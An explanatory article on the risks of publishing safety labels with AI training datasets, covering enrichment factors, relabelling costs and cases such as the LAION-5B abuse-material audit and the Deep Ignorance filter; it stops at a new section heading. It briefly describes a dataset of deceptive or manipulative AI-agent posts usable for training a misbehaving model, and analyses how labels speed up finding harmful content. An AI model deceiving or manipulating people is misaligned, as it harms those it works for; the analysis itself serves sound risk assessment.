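# Releasing Datasets Labelled for Harmful Content: When the Labels Make Harm Easier to Find

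## What safety labels are and why their release is disputed

A safety label is a mark or score indicating that a document, image or passage contains personal data, toxicity, dangerous knowledge or other harmful content. AI developers label their training text and images mostly so that they can remove harmful items. Many also publish their datasets so that other people can reuse them and check the work, and must then decide whether to include the labels. Published labels help researchers find harmful items to remove or study, but they also help people who want to read those items or train a harmful model on them.

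### What labelling adds to a training corpus

A training corpus is the body of text from which a language model learns. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the model after each batch of predictions. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest public examples. The team extracted text from 7.2 petabytes of archived web pages, identified its language and removed near-duplicates, which left about 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages. For 23 languages, fluent speakers checked random samples, on average 348 documents each, and put pornography below 2% in most languages. Nobody can read the whole corpus, so most of what is known about the rest comes from software.

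Labelling usually takes two steps, because a large model costs too much to run over a whole corpus. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of Portuguese language models, describes using a large model to score 700,000 documents for toxicity. The developers then trained much smaller models to predict those scores and used these models to label the whole corpus of about 375 million documents. The dataset stores each document's score in an extra field beside the text.

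Labels come in several forms. Take an invented page, the spring newsletter of a gardening club:

- A document score is one number for the whole page. The newsletter might get 1 on a scale from 0 to 5, because it mentions slug poison. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, score web pages on a scale of this kind.
- A marked span picks out exact words or characters, here the digits of the club secretary's phone number. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, go down to single tokens.
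- A category tag names the kind of content, for example "chemicals, neutral discussion". Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sort pages under five harms and mark each page as safe, topical or toxic. A news report about a riot is topical, while a page urging people to riot is toxic.
- A written justification gives the reason in words: "mentions slug pellets, with advice to keep them away from pets". Maini and colleagues had a model write a short one with every score, partly because this made the scores better.

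Some kinds of label reveal more than others. Anyone with the scores can sort a corpus from most to least harmful. Spans show where the harmful text is, so a person doesn't have to read the whole page, and tags let them search for a particular kind of harm. A justification can summarise the harmful detail, so it may need protection even when the score does not.

### What the labels are for

Safety labels are mainly used to filter data before training. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a classifier scored every document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers removed the highest-scoring documents and trained a model from scratch on the rest. It answered 30.8% of multiple-choice questions about such weapons correctly, compared with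 33.7% without filtering. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin over chance. Performance on harmless tests did not drop significantly.

Finer labels can make filtering more effective. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical tokens. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with roughly one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Simpler filtering is now ordinary practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing explicit material and sensitive personal data from the training text.

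In unlearning, developers try to remove unwanted material from a model after training. They use labelled examples of that material, for instance by adjusting the model so that it predicts those examples worse. Chen and colleagues prefer filtering because people can often still extract the "unlearned" knowledge and because unlearning can damage useful abilities.

Labels also help train detectors. *Meddies-PII* (2026) describes one million invented documents in seventeen languages, with personal data marked in each, for training software that removes identifying details from clinical records. Many of the 5,100 documents in a separate test set contain the kind of noise found in scanned pages and speech transcripts.

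Some developers leave harmful passages in the training data and tag them. Maini and colleagues inserted a marker into such passages during training, so that the model learned to associate the marker with unsafe text. When the trained model generates text, a search procedure favours continuations after which the marker is unlikely to appear. Together with the other measures in their paper, this cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 38.8% to 8.4%. Chen and colleagues object to tagging in general because the model still learns the harmful material, and a clever prompt may bring it out.

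The last use is outside audit. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports on the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a public web corpus whose makers had replaced email addresses and similar details with placeholders. The auditors found placeholders in 3.74% of the documents they sampled and a surviving email address in only 0.009%. They could compare the two because the placeholders had been left in the text. The 2023 audit of LAION-5B, a public index of web images, similarly used labels released with the data.

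### Base rate, precision, recall and uplift

The base rate is the share of harmful items in the whole dataset. Mendu and colleagues put toxic pages at 2.1% to 4.1% of the web corpora they examined. The flagged set is everything the labelling process marks as harmful. Precision is the share of that set that is actually harmful, and recall is the share of all harmful items that are flagged. Flagging more pages usually raises recall but lowers precision, because more harmless pages are flagged too.

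The classifier that Mendu and colleagues trained reached a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.81 on toxic pages. Both figures need some care because the test treated a large model's labels as correct, and that model scored 0.87 and 0.79 against human experts. The researchers had also removed some of the safe pages before the test, and precision depends heavily on the share of pages that are toxic.

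Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier catches 80% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a test set of a million pages, half of them harmful, it flags 400,000 harmful pages and 5,000 harmless ones, a precision of almost 99%. In a million ordinary web pages, of which 3% are harmful, the same classifier flags 24,000 harmful pages and 9,700 harmless ones, and its precision drops to about 71%. Even so, a person opening pages from the second flagged set would find about seven in ten harmful, compared with three in a hundred without the labels.

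Uplift is how much a release increases a person's ability to do harm. Unlike the other three quantities, it cannot be computed from the dataset alone, because it depends on who the person is, what they already have and what else they could find. A precise list of harmful pages gives little uplift to someone who could have found the same pages with an ordinary search engine.

### Content and pointers

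This kind of problem is usually called an information hazard, a term coined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* stresses that this means a risk of harm, not a certainty. Information can carry a hazard and still be worth publishing.

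Two of Bostrom's types of information hazard matter most for labels. A data hazard comes from specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. Pointing out which information matters can also be dangerous, even when the content is already known, and Bostrom calls this an attention hazard. He reasons that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary "faces a vast search task" in finding the ones that would work best. Anyone who directs attention to a small, potent subset does part of that search for them. On this view, further discussion of something already public can still do further harm.

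A safety label on text that is already public is mainly an attention hazard. *The Punjabi Geet Toxicity Dataset (PGT-FG)* (2026) is an especially clear example. Its annotation file gives toxicity labels and a source reference for each song segment, but omits the lyrics for copyright reasons unrelated to safety. The file therefore contains no harmful text, but people can use it to find some.

The distinction is not always clear. If a web page has disappeared but the corpus holds a copy, publishing that copy makes the content available again, and the label makes it easy to find. The definition also covers only true information, so wrongly flagged items fall outside it. This is another reason precision matters, since an adversary with a flagged set full of mistakes still has to do much of the search.

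### The case for holding back and the case for openness

Those who oppose releasing labels worry that labelling makes scattered harmful content easier to find. In *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, a paper on natural language processing, Kirk, Birhane and colleagues (2022) distinguish harmful text that researchers come across by accident from harmful text they seek out. They consider deliberate collections riskier in one respect, because the harmful text in them is more concentrated. They were mostly concerned for the people in the data and for the annotators and readers who have to look at it, but this concentration also helps adversaries. It also makes a flagged set convenient for training a model to misbehave. Such caution has shaped what researchers release. For example, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, published their code and models but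 withheld their filtered data.

*Tucano 2 Cool*, by contrast, released the 2.9 million documents labelled most toxic as a separate subset for research on detecting toxicity in Portuguese. It also released the scores and the classifiers. Its general argument is that few projects disclose everything needed to reproduce a model, and that this holds back later work on languages with few resources.

Labelling errors are another good reason to release labels, since outsiders can hardly find the errors without seeing which items a developer flagged. Kirk and colleagues point out that crude filters can remove the language that whole communities use to talk about sexual health. They also cite a study in which annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black language as less toxic. Mendu and colleagues traced most of their classifier's false positives to pages that report on hateful acts or statements.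 *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a web corpus for minority languages, gives false positives as the main reason for including tags such as "adult" and leaving any removal to the user.

Another argument for release is that it adds little risk. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) presents a dataset of posts from a social platform for AI agents, some of them deceptive or manipulative, and concedes that someone could train a misbehaving model on it. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) either on these posts or on an equal amount of Reddit text. General abilities declined by a similar amount in both cases, so the researchers infer that the dataset is only marginally riskier than social media data that anyone can already get. This is the right kind of comparison because it tests what the release adds, but lost general ability is an indirect measure of how well a model would deceive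 people.

Bostrom notes that clumsy attempts to keep information secret often backfire, because an adversary may take the secrecy as a sign that the information is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s helped make it a bestseller, even though the book was rather dull.

The dispute depends heavily on whether relabelling is cheap, and the evidence is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that a poor classifier can still filter very effectively, given enough computing power for training, if the developer accepts lower precision in return for higher recall. Poor labels may be less useful to an adversary, because someone looking for the worst items has to read what the labels turn up and so needs precision, whereas a developer who is filtering can discard some innocent pages.

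Even with the resources of a leading laboratory, Chen and colleagues had trouble filtering a real corpus. Their best classifier on an artificial test set was a large model following written instructions, but adding it as a second filtering step on the real corpus made the results slightly worse. The case for releasing labels looks strong for ordinary toxicity, since anyone can download a capable model and use it to score text, but weaker where good labels depend on scarce expertise.

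People on both sides also choose partial release. Oepen and colleagues firmly support openness, and their corpus includes every match from a tool that detects personal data, as annotations meant to protect the people concerned. But they removed any document that a scanner flagged for leaked passwords or similar credentials. Maini and colleagues propose a "report card" that gives each dataset's safety score and the frequency of each category of harm, without identifying individual pages.

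Statistical agencies faced a similar problem long before AI developers did, because they have to publish useful figures about a population without exposing the people in it. Their methods are called disclosure control, and three of them apply to labelled datasets. Suppression means withholding items, labels or details from a release. Tiered access means giving users different amounts of the data, depending on who they are and what they need. Synthetic data replaces the real records with ones generated by a model or rule.

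## Measuring how far labels concentrate harmful items

The enrichment factor, E, partly measures how much published labels could help someone find harmful items. It is the share of flagged items that are harmful (precision) divided by the share of all items in the dataset that are harmful (the base rate). If 3% of a dataset is harmful and 60% of the flagged set is harmful, E is 20. An E of 1 means that the labels do no better than picking items at random.

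Drug researchers use the same measure to judge software that ranks chemical compounds, because only a few compounds in a large collection are useful. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) applies it to hazardous molecules, dividing their share near the top of a ranked list by their share in the whole dataset.

### Two ways to calculate enrichment

Suppose a dataset has N items, of which H are harmful. The labels flag F items, and T of those really are harmful. Precision is T/F and the base rate is H/N, so:

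E = (T/F) ÷ (H/N)

Rearranging the same four numbers gives:

E = (T/H) ÷ (F/N)

Here T/H is recall and F/N is the flagged share of the dataset, so E also equals recall divided by flagged share. This form is useful because nobody knows H for a large corpus, but anyone with the labels can count the flags. Recall can be estimated from a sample of known harmful items, as long as the sample is representative and was collected without using the labels. If the labels flag 80 out of 100 such items, recall is about 80%, however many harmful items the corpus contains.

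This version also limits E, because recall can't exceed 100%. Labels that flag 5% of a dataset can have an enrichment factor of at most 20.

Suppose a hypothetical corpus of a million documents contains 1,000 harmful ones. The labels flag 10,000 documents, of which 800 are harmful. Precision is 8% and the base rate is 0.1%, so E is 80. Dividing recall (80%) by the flagged share (1%) also gives 80.

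A person opening documents at random from the whole corpus would read about 1,000 for each harmful one (1 divided by the base rate). In the flagged set, they would read 12 to 13 (1 divided by precision). Researchers who screen scientific literature call this figure the "number needed to read". *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* gives the example of a search that returns 1,000 records, 8 of them relevant, so a reviewer has to read 125 for each relevant one.

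Labelling also leaves a smaller proportion of harmful documents in the unflagged set. In the invented corpus, the 990,000 unflagged documents contain 200 harmful ones, or about 1 in 5,000. Anyone who wanted those as well would have to read almost the whole corpus.

### Precision and enrichment can move in opposite directions

The invented classifier described earlier catches 80% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Its precision fell from almost 99% on the half-harmful test set to 71% on ordinary web pages, but E rose from about 2, the maximum when half the pages are harmful, to about 24. If only one page in 100,000 were harmful, precision would be below 0.1% and E would be almost 80.

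As harmful items get rarer, the same classifier has lower precision but higher enrichment (E). A dataset owner needs E to estimate how much work the labels save someone looking for harmful items, and precision to estimate how much work remains.

It is rarely possible to check this on real data, because the owner of a flagged set usually can't tell which flags are wrong. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, found an exception in finance. They had a detector that scanned the prices of US stock-index futures for jumps caused by economic announcements, and they also had official records of when announcements really took place. They ran the detector on three lists of candidate dates:

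- On the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, every candidate was a real announcement, and so was every detection.
- On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of candidates were real, and 9.0% of detections were false.
- On a list of mid-month business days, 10.5% of candidates were real, and 81.7% of detections were false.

Someone who averaged the precision from the calendar and the Fridays would have expected 95.5% on the business days. The actual figure was 18.3%.

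Their numbers also give the enrichment factor, E. On the Federal Reserve's calendar, where precision was perfect, E was 1, because a random pick would have been just as accurate. On the business days, where most detections were false, E was about 1.7. Safety labels tested only on a hand-picked set full of harmful examples could likewise show high precision even if they barely concentrate harmful items.

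Huang and colleagues also warn against pooling results. Across all three lists, 59% of detections were false, but that rate isn't representative of any one list. Pooling causes the same problem in a corpus that mixes forum posts, news pages and source code, so it makes sense to measure each kind of source separately.

Another mistake is to estimate the base rate by counting flags. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) examines this error on online platforms and concludes that for rare content, false positives matter much more than misses. Suppose one page in 1,000 is harmful and the owner uses the invented classifier above. It will flag about 1.1% of the corpus, eleven times the true share. An owner who took 1.1% as the base rate would calculate an E of about 7 instead of about 74.

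Checking a random sample by hand avoids this but takes a lot of reading. If one page in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 10,000 pages would contain only about ten harmful ones. This is the main practical reason to work from recall and flagged share instead.

### The 2023 audit of LAION-5B

LAION-5B is an index of about 5.85 billion links to images on the public web, with captions and some automatic scores but not the images themselves. One score estimates how likely an image is to be unsafe, mainly in the sense of sexually explicit. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of the dataset. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel combined several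 automatic methods, mostly comparing digital fingerprints of the linked images with those of known abuse images.

For the audit, Thiel concentrated on links that LAION's own classifier had marked as unsafe and submitted those for matching, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The researchers did not view the images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could. The audit found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside parties validated 1,008 of them.

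In his report, Thiel calls this "inherently a significant undercount", because the lists of known images are incomplete, links die and classifiers make mistakes. He told Hendrix (2023), in an interview for *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that about 30% of the links checked were already dead and that the classifier's labels had been "definitely helpful to this research".

Later figures give a rough idea of how much the labels helped. LAION (2024), which announced a cleaned version of the dataset, reported that 2,236 of the original links matched lists of known or suspected material from child-protection organisations and from Thiel. LAION released two new versions, and for the stricter one it removed the roughly 3% of the dataset that scored high enough to be considered probably explicit. Nearly all the matches were in that 3%. Dividing a recall of close to 100% by a flagged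 share of 3% gives an E of roughly 30.

That estimate may be too high. Thiel supplied many of the fingerprints, and his search had started from the label, so images that the label missed were less likely to be on his list.

Even so, the auditor saved a lot of time. Thiel recalled that the matching service he used accepted about five queries a second by default. At that speed, checking every link in LAION-5B would take 37 years, but checking the 3% would take a little over a year.

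Anyone who downloaded the dataset also got the label, which would narrow a search by the same factor whatever their purpose. But the base rate was so low that, even with an enrichment of 30, only one in nearly 80,000 flagged links was a match. The audit succeeded because Thiel could combine the label with fingerprint lists. The low match rate is only limited reassurance for someone releasing such a label, since people can combine it with other clues, and even a few finds are serious when the material is this harmful.

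Thiel and LAION disagree about the total. Thiel told Hendrix that his "gut feeling" was that the total was two to five times what he had found. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says that it refutes claims of many thousands. However, LAION looked only for exact copies of images and links that the organisations had already listed, so its figure can't rule out images that nobody had yet reported.

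### NudeNet and datasets collected for a purpose

A dataset can concentrate harmful items even without labels if its makers sought out sources where such items are common. NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and adult websites, and researchers use it to train software that detects nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 images in it that the charity knew or suspected to be sexual abuse material or other abusive images of minors. More than 120 showed victims the charity described as identified or known.

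The dataset had been available for download since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it looked at more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. The website that hosted the dataset no longer offers the identified images.

About one image in 1,000 in NudeNet was on the charity's list of known or suspected material. In LAION-5B the figure was about one link in 2.6 million, so the material was roughly 2,500 times as concentrated in NudeNet. Because NudeNet is mostly sexual images, a fairer comparison is with the explicit 3% of LAION-5B, where the ratio is more than 70.

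These ratios are only approximate, because the two counts measure different things:

- People reviewed images from NudeNet by hand, as well as using image-matching software. LAION compared fingerprints and never opened a link.
- The NudeNet total includes some abusive images of minors that may not count as sexual abuse material.
- NudeNet contains the images themselves. Many of the LAION links were probably dead by the time anyone counted them.
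- The searches used different lists of known material, at different times.

Some of these differences understate the abuse material in LAION-5B, while counting dead links overstates it. Neither count is complete. The NudeNet review, for example, did not search for abuse material that was new to the charity. But only a very large error could close a 2,500-fold gap. If the LAION-5B count had missed nine out of every ten relevant links, the density of abuse material in NudeNet would still be about 250 times higher.

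The comparison matters to anyone who builds a dataset for training detectors, because such a dataset is already close to a flagged set, and removing the label column would do little to change that.

### How poor labels weaken concentration

Labels can also be much less accurate than they look. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested a way of teaching a model values early by adding short moral reflections to its training documents. To choose the documents, they scored a large corpus from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe) with the classifier from Maini and colleagues' project, and 4.7% of documents scored 3 or more. They then had a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, rescore samples of those documents.

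| Original score | Share of corpus | What the second scoring found |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.7% | 85% got a lower score |
| 4 | 1.0% | 98% got a lower score |
| 5 | 1.0% | 2.7% confirmed as severe, 61% benign |

Typical false positives at the top included spam, source code, safety data sheets and domain ownership records. The researchers accepted these errors because a false positive only added a reflection to a harmless page, while a miss left a harmful page without one.

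These errors hinder anyone looking for severe material. A score of 5 is supposed to mean that a document is severe, but a person would have to open about 37 documents with that score to find one that the stronger model also rated severe.

Labels with very low precision can still have high enrichment. Out of 1,000 documents originally scored 3 or 4, the stronger model rescored only three as severe. The share of severe documents was therefore about nine times as high at the top score as just below it, although an estimate based on three documents could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

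Nobody can calculate E for the whole corpus from this audit, because Minder and colleagues did not check documents that scored below 3, which made up more than 95% of the total. If none of the unchecked documents were severe, the base rate would be about 0.04% and E for the top score would be about 70. If one in 1,000 of them were severe, E would fall to about 20, because even a small error rate adds many severe documents when it applies to almost the entire corpus.

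Perfect labels that flagged 1% of a corpus would have an E of 100, and the real labels may have an E close to that. Their precision is far worse, because severe documents turned out to be much rarer than the scores implied. An owner who learned only that "97% of the top scores are wrong" might wrongly conclude that the labels were useless to an adversary.

The kind of false positive also matters, because a person with bad intentions might find some use for borderline material but not for domain records or spam. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* reports that, on the platforms it covers, experts who reviewed wrongly flagged items usually found them borderline rather than innocent.

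### Severity and graded scores

The enrichment factor counts every harmful item equally, so it can hide large differences in what a release exposes. *BingoGuard* (2025) grades the severity of harmful text written by AI models. On its scale for invasion of privacy, text that only discusses the subject is at level 1, general instructions are at level 2, detailed instructions at level 3 and instructions that a reader could act on at level 4. Two flagged sets could have the same precision and the same E even if one is mostly discussion and the other is mostly usable instructions.

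Differences like this appear even among items that are all illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse imagery, grades criminal material from A, the most severe, to C. In 2025 it put 65% of AI-generated videos in category A, compared with 43% of other videos, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*.

One remedy is to calculate E separately for each level of severity, counting only items at that level or above as harmful. Labels may concentrate rude language only a little but dangerous instructions a great deal, or the reverse.

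Graded scores raise a further problem, because a reader can sort by them and start with the highest-scoring documents. The next table again uses the invented corpus of a million documents, 1,000 of them harmful, assuming the owner has released a score for every document.

| Documents opened, from the top | Harmful ones found | Precision | E | Opened per find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 700 | 1.4 |
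| 1,000 | 400 | 40% | 400 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 80 | 12.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1,000 |

If the owner had released only a yes-or-no flag on the top 10,000 documents, a reader would open 12 or 13 of them to find each harmful one. With the scores, a reader can sort the documents, and most of the first hundred are harmful. Once scores are public, E depends on how far down the list a person reads, and someone who wants only a few harmful items will read just the top.

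Ash and Hughes-Oliver (2022), in *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, describe a standard way to draw this, called the hit enrichment curve. It plots the share of all sought-after items found against the share of the list examined. At any point, E is the height divided by the horizontal distance, which is recall divided by flagged share. A steep start means that the score ranks many of the sought-after items at the very top of the list.

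Which items rank highest depends on what the score measures. Many classifiers give a probability that an item is harmful, which puts the clearest cases first, but these are not necessarily the worst. A severity score is meant to put the worst first, which is the order moderators want. For example, *Triaging Content Severity in Online Mental Health Forums* (2017) describes software that sorts posts into four levels according to signs of self-harm, so that moderators can reach people in immediate danger as soon as possible. The same order would also help anyone looking for vulnerable people to hurt.

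Estimates are also least certain at the top of the list, because it contains so few items. Ash and Hughes-Oliver's example drug-screening dataset has about 3,200 compounds, of which 85 are active. The top 0.1% is three compounds, so one more or one fewer active compound among them would change E by almost 13. To get a reliable figure for the highest scores, an owner has to check many more of those items than a random sample of the flagged set would include.

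## Estimating what the labels save someone who means harm

The enrichment factor compares using the labels with picking documents at random, but nobody who means harm would search at random. They would use the easiest method they had, such as a search engine, a chatbot or labels they made themselves. The counterfactual test therefore measures uplift as the difference between what that person could do with the labels and what they could do if the owner had withheld them.

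### Comparing labels with the next best method

In the invented corpus, 1,000 of the million documents are harmful, and the labels identify 800 of them. Suppose an ordinary keyword search returns 20,000 documents, 500 of them harmful, and someone wants to find ten harmful documents.

| Method | Precision | Documents opened to find ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random picking | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Keyword search | 2.5% | 400 |
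| Labels | 8% | 125 |

The labels have an enrichment factor of 80, but they are only about three times as good as the search at picking out harmful documents. At a minute per document, they save 165 hours compared with reading at random, but under five hours compared with using the search. The saving also depends on how many harmful documents the person wants. Someone who wants 700 could not get them from this search, because it finds only 500.

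Reading time is only one of the things labels can save:

- **Money** pays for computing, paid data and other people's work.
- **Time** includes reading, waiting for software to run and fixing it when it fails.
- **Expertise** is the ability to tell a dangerous document from a harmless one that uses the same vocabulary.
- **Knowing what to look for** comes before any search. A person can't type in the name of a technique they have never heard of.

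Adding these up into one dollar figure is a mistake, because different people lack different things. A well-funded group can easily rent computers but may not know which of a thousand papers matters. A trained biologist may already know that and gain little from the labels. Category tags and written justifications are the labels most likely to supply expertise or a starting point, while a score alone mostly saves time.

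Even people with lawful aims use safety scores to find the content those scores flag. In *Is this pre or post the stanford report for CSAM?*, a discussion on the dataset-hosting site Hugging Face, the user mattmdjaga wanted legal adult images and called LAION's score for unsafe images "quite useful".

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure what the labels save. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (OpenAI, 2024) describes one for chatbots. OpenAI randomly gave 50 biology experts and 50 students either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4, and set them tasks related to making a biological threat. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots now. The design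 would still suit labels well, with one group getting the corpus and ordinary tools and the other getting the labels too. A harmless stand-in topic would keep the trial safe.

### Relabelling cost: the Deep Ignorance filter

Relabelling cost is what someone without the labels would have to spend to produce equally good ones. The labels can't save a person more than that, and they save less if a search engine would serve the person's purpose.

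*Deep Ignorance* has enough detail for a worked example. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to train models that lacked "proxy" knowledge, meaning biology that is fairly harmless in itself but stands in for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. They took their definition from WMDP, a public benchmark whose makers also assembled 24,453 scientific papers containing such knowledge. The filter had two stages:

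1. **A term list.** Llama 3.3 70B, a large model that anyone can download, extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers and then checked each term again. This left 6,178 terms. A simple text-matching program looked for them in 409.9 million pretraining documents. About 92% contained too few to need further attention, leaving some 34.5 million.
2. **A small classifier.** The team trained ModernBERT-Large, a compact text classifier, on about 198,000 examples and used it to judge the documents that the first stage had picked out. The examples included expert-labelled papers, rewrites of papers as lectures, exams and articles, and web pages that the Llama model had labelled. The rewrites were needed because web text rarely looks like a scientific paper.

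The first stage accounts for most of the saving, because matching words takes almost no compute compared with running a model. It is also imprecise, since a set containing 8.4% of the corpus can have an enrichment factor of at most 12. At its most selective setting, the two-stage filter removed 0.94% of pretraining documents, which raises the maximum to about 106, but that set still contains almost four million documents.

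On the team's broader test set, the term list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. The recall figure doesn't show how much of the relevant material on ordinary web pages the list would catch. Some of the test documents were web pages that had been selected using the list, so it was almost certain to catch them, and most of the rest came from the same collection of papers as the terms.

The whole filtering run took about 1.5 days on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 2,880 GPU-hours. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the rental price of an H100 at $2.95 an hour in late November, so the same run would cost about $8,500. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives October prices of $2.74 for completed rentals and $3.53 for advertised ones, at which the run would cost $7,900 to $10,200.

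A skilled engineer could probably do the filtering for less. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that building and applying the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, including those used to generate text for it. During training, each of their chips averaged 5.58 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At that speed, the work would take about 130 GPU-hours and cost under $400. Real filtering would be slower, because text matching runs on ordinary processors and small classifiers use large chips inefficiently. But the gap suggests that the 80 chips were idle for much of the run.

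Neither figure includes the cost of expertise. WMDP reports spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests, more than 20 times the cost of the filtering run. O'Brien and colleagues could build on this work because the papers are available to researchers who apply. An owner estimating the cost of relabelling therefore has to check what others have already released, since one group's expert labels can make relabelling cheap for everyone else.

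### What withholding the filtered-out documents protects

The paper, its project pages and the WMDP collection make different parts of the filter available:

| Part | Availability |
|---|---|
| Both training corpora, unfiltered | Public |
| Code for filtering and testing | Public |
| Prompts, training settings and a sample of 100 terms | Printed in the paper |
| Models trained on filtered data | Public |
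| Expert-labelled WMDP papers | On application to WMDP's makers |
| Full term list and trained classifier | Not listed in the project's Hugging Face collection |
| Documents that the filter removed | Withheld |

O'Brien and colleagues say they could be relatively open because the knowledge they filtered is only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They withheld the removed documents "in an abundance of caution". Their Hugging Face collection lists both published corpora as unfiltered, so nobody can find the removed documents by comparing filtered and unfiltered versions.

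There is a good argument that this protects very little, because every removed document is still in the public corpus and the paper explains how to build the filter. A competent engineer with access to the WMDP papers could make a similar set for less than the price of a used car. They wouldn't need to filter all 409.9 million documents, and filtering a tenth of the corpus would cost roughly a tenth as much. Someone who only wanted to read about the subject wouldn't need to build a set at all, because most of the concentrated material comes from published science, which they could find with a free literature search.

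However, the $8,500 price applies only to someone who already knows how to run a cluster, train a classifier and notice when it has gone wrong. A finished set would have been free and required none of these skills. WMDP's application process is another hurdle, though a low one, and leaves a record of who applied. Withholding the set also does little to hinder honest researchers, because they are the people best able to rebuild it.

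Anyone as capable as those researchers can also rebuild the set, so withholding it mainly stops people who have bad intentions but little technical skill. Many of them would struggle to do much with millions of biology documents, though they might still use the set to train a model, which requires no reading. O'Brien and colleagues expect that good data may become the main bottleneck for people trying to put the removed knowledge back into a filtered model.

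For this set, the protection was probably small at the time of the decision and is smaller now. The same decision would protect much more if the filter targeted truly dangerous knowledge and no one had published expert labels to build on. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the expertise for such a set would be substantially harder to obtain, and that expertise, rather than chip rental, would then make up most of the relabelling cost.

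### How falling AI prices change the estimate

An estimate of the relabelling cost goes out of date quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. They found that the price of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. The rate was 75-fold a year when a model had just reached the score, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year.

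Suppose a model good enough to label dangerous biology costs $1 per million tokens, an invented price. The *Deep Ignorance* pretraining corpus has about 500 billion tokens, so reading it all would cost $500,000. If the price fell 13-fold a year, the same job would cost about $38,000 after one year and $3,000 after two. If it fell fivefold a year, the job would still cost $20,000 after two years. Someone unwilling to wait could filter the corpus with a term list first and pay the model to read only the 8.4% that remained, cutting the cost to about $42,000 immediately.

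This matters most for labels that depend on expertise. If only the newest and most expensive model can recognise a dangerous passage, withholding its labels may work well for a few months, until the price drops sharply. Stronger models also make better labels, as the second scoring by Claude Opus 4.6 showed in the previous section. Someone who relabels an old corpus might therefore produce a more precise flagged set than the one its owner withheld.

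The 13-fold figure is only a rough guide here. None of the five benchmarks measures how well a model labels harmful text, and Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. The figure also combines the effects of better models, better software and competition, and does not mean that chips are getting cheaper to rent. In mid-October, one measure of H100 rental prices was 4.6% higher than a month earlier, according to EconoTimes. The small classifier from 2025 would cost about as much to run today as it did then, unless someone improved the software. Finally, a person who lacks the expertise to label documents can't tell whether a model has labelled them correctly.

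As AI gets cheaper, published labels save a person less work, but AI can also help that person do more harm with what they find. O'Brien (2026), in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, thinks he underrated this help in 2025. *Deep Ignorance* had argued that a model with a search tool offered limited uplift, since a person could use the same tool directly. By autumn 2026 O'Brien, who can code, was getting "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automated his experiments. An owner therefore can't conclude that a release has become safe just because the labels are easy to reproduce. The release adds less than before, but if the labels still save the person a step, that person may now be able to do more harm after taking it.

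### Precedents from published lists

There is little direct evidence on whether adversaries use safety labels. But people have published other lists of harmful, vulnerable or valuable things, and some of the results are documented.

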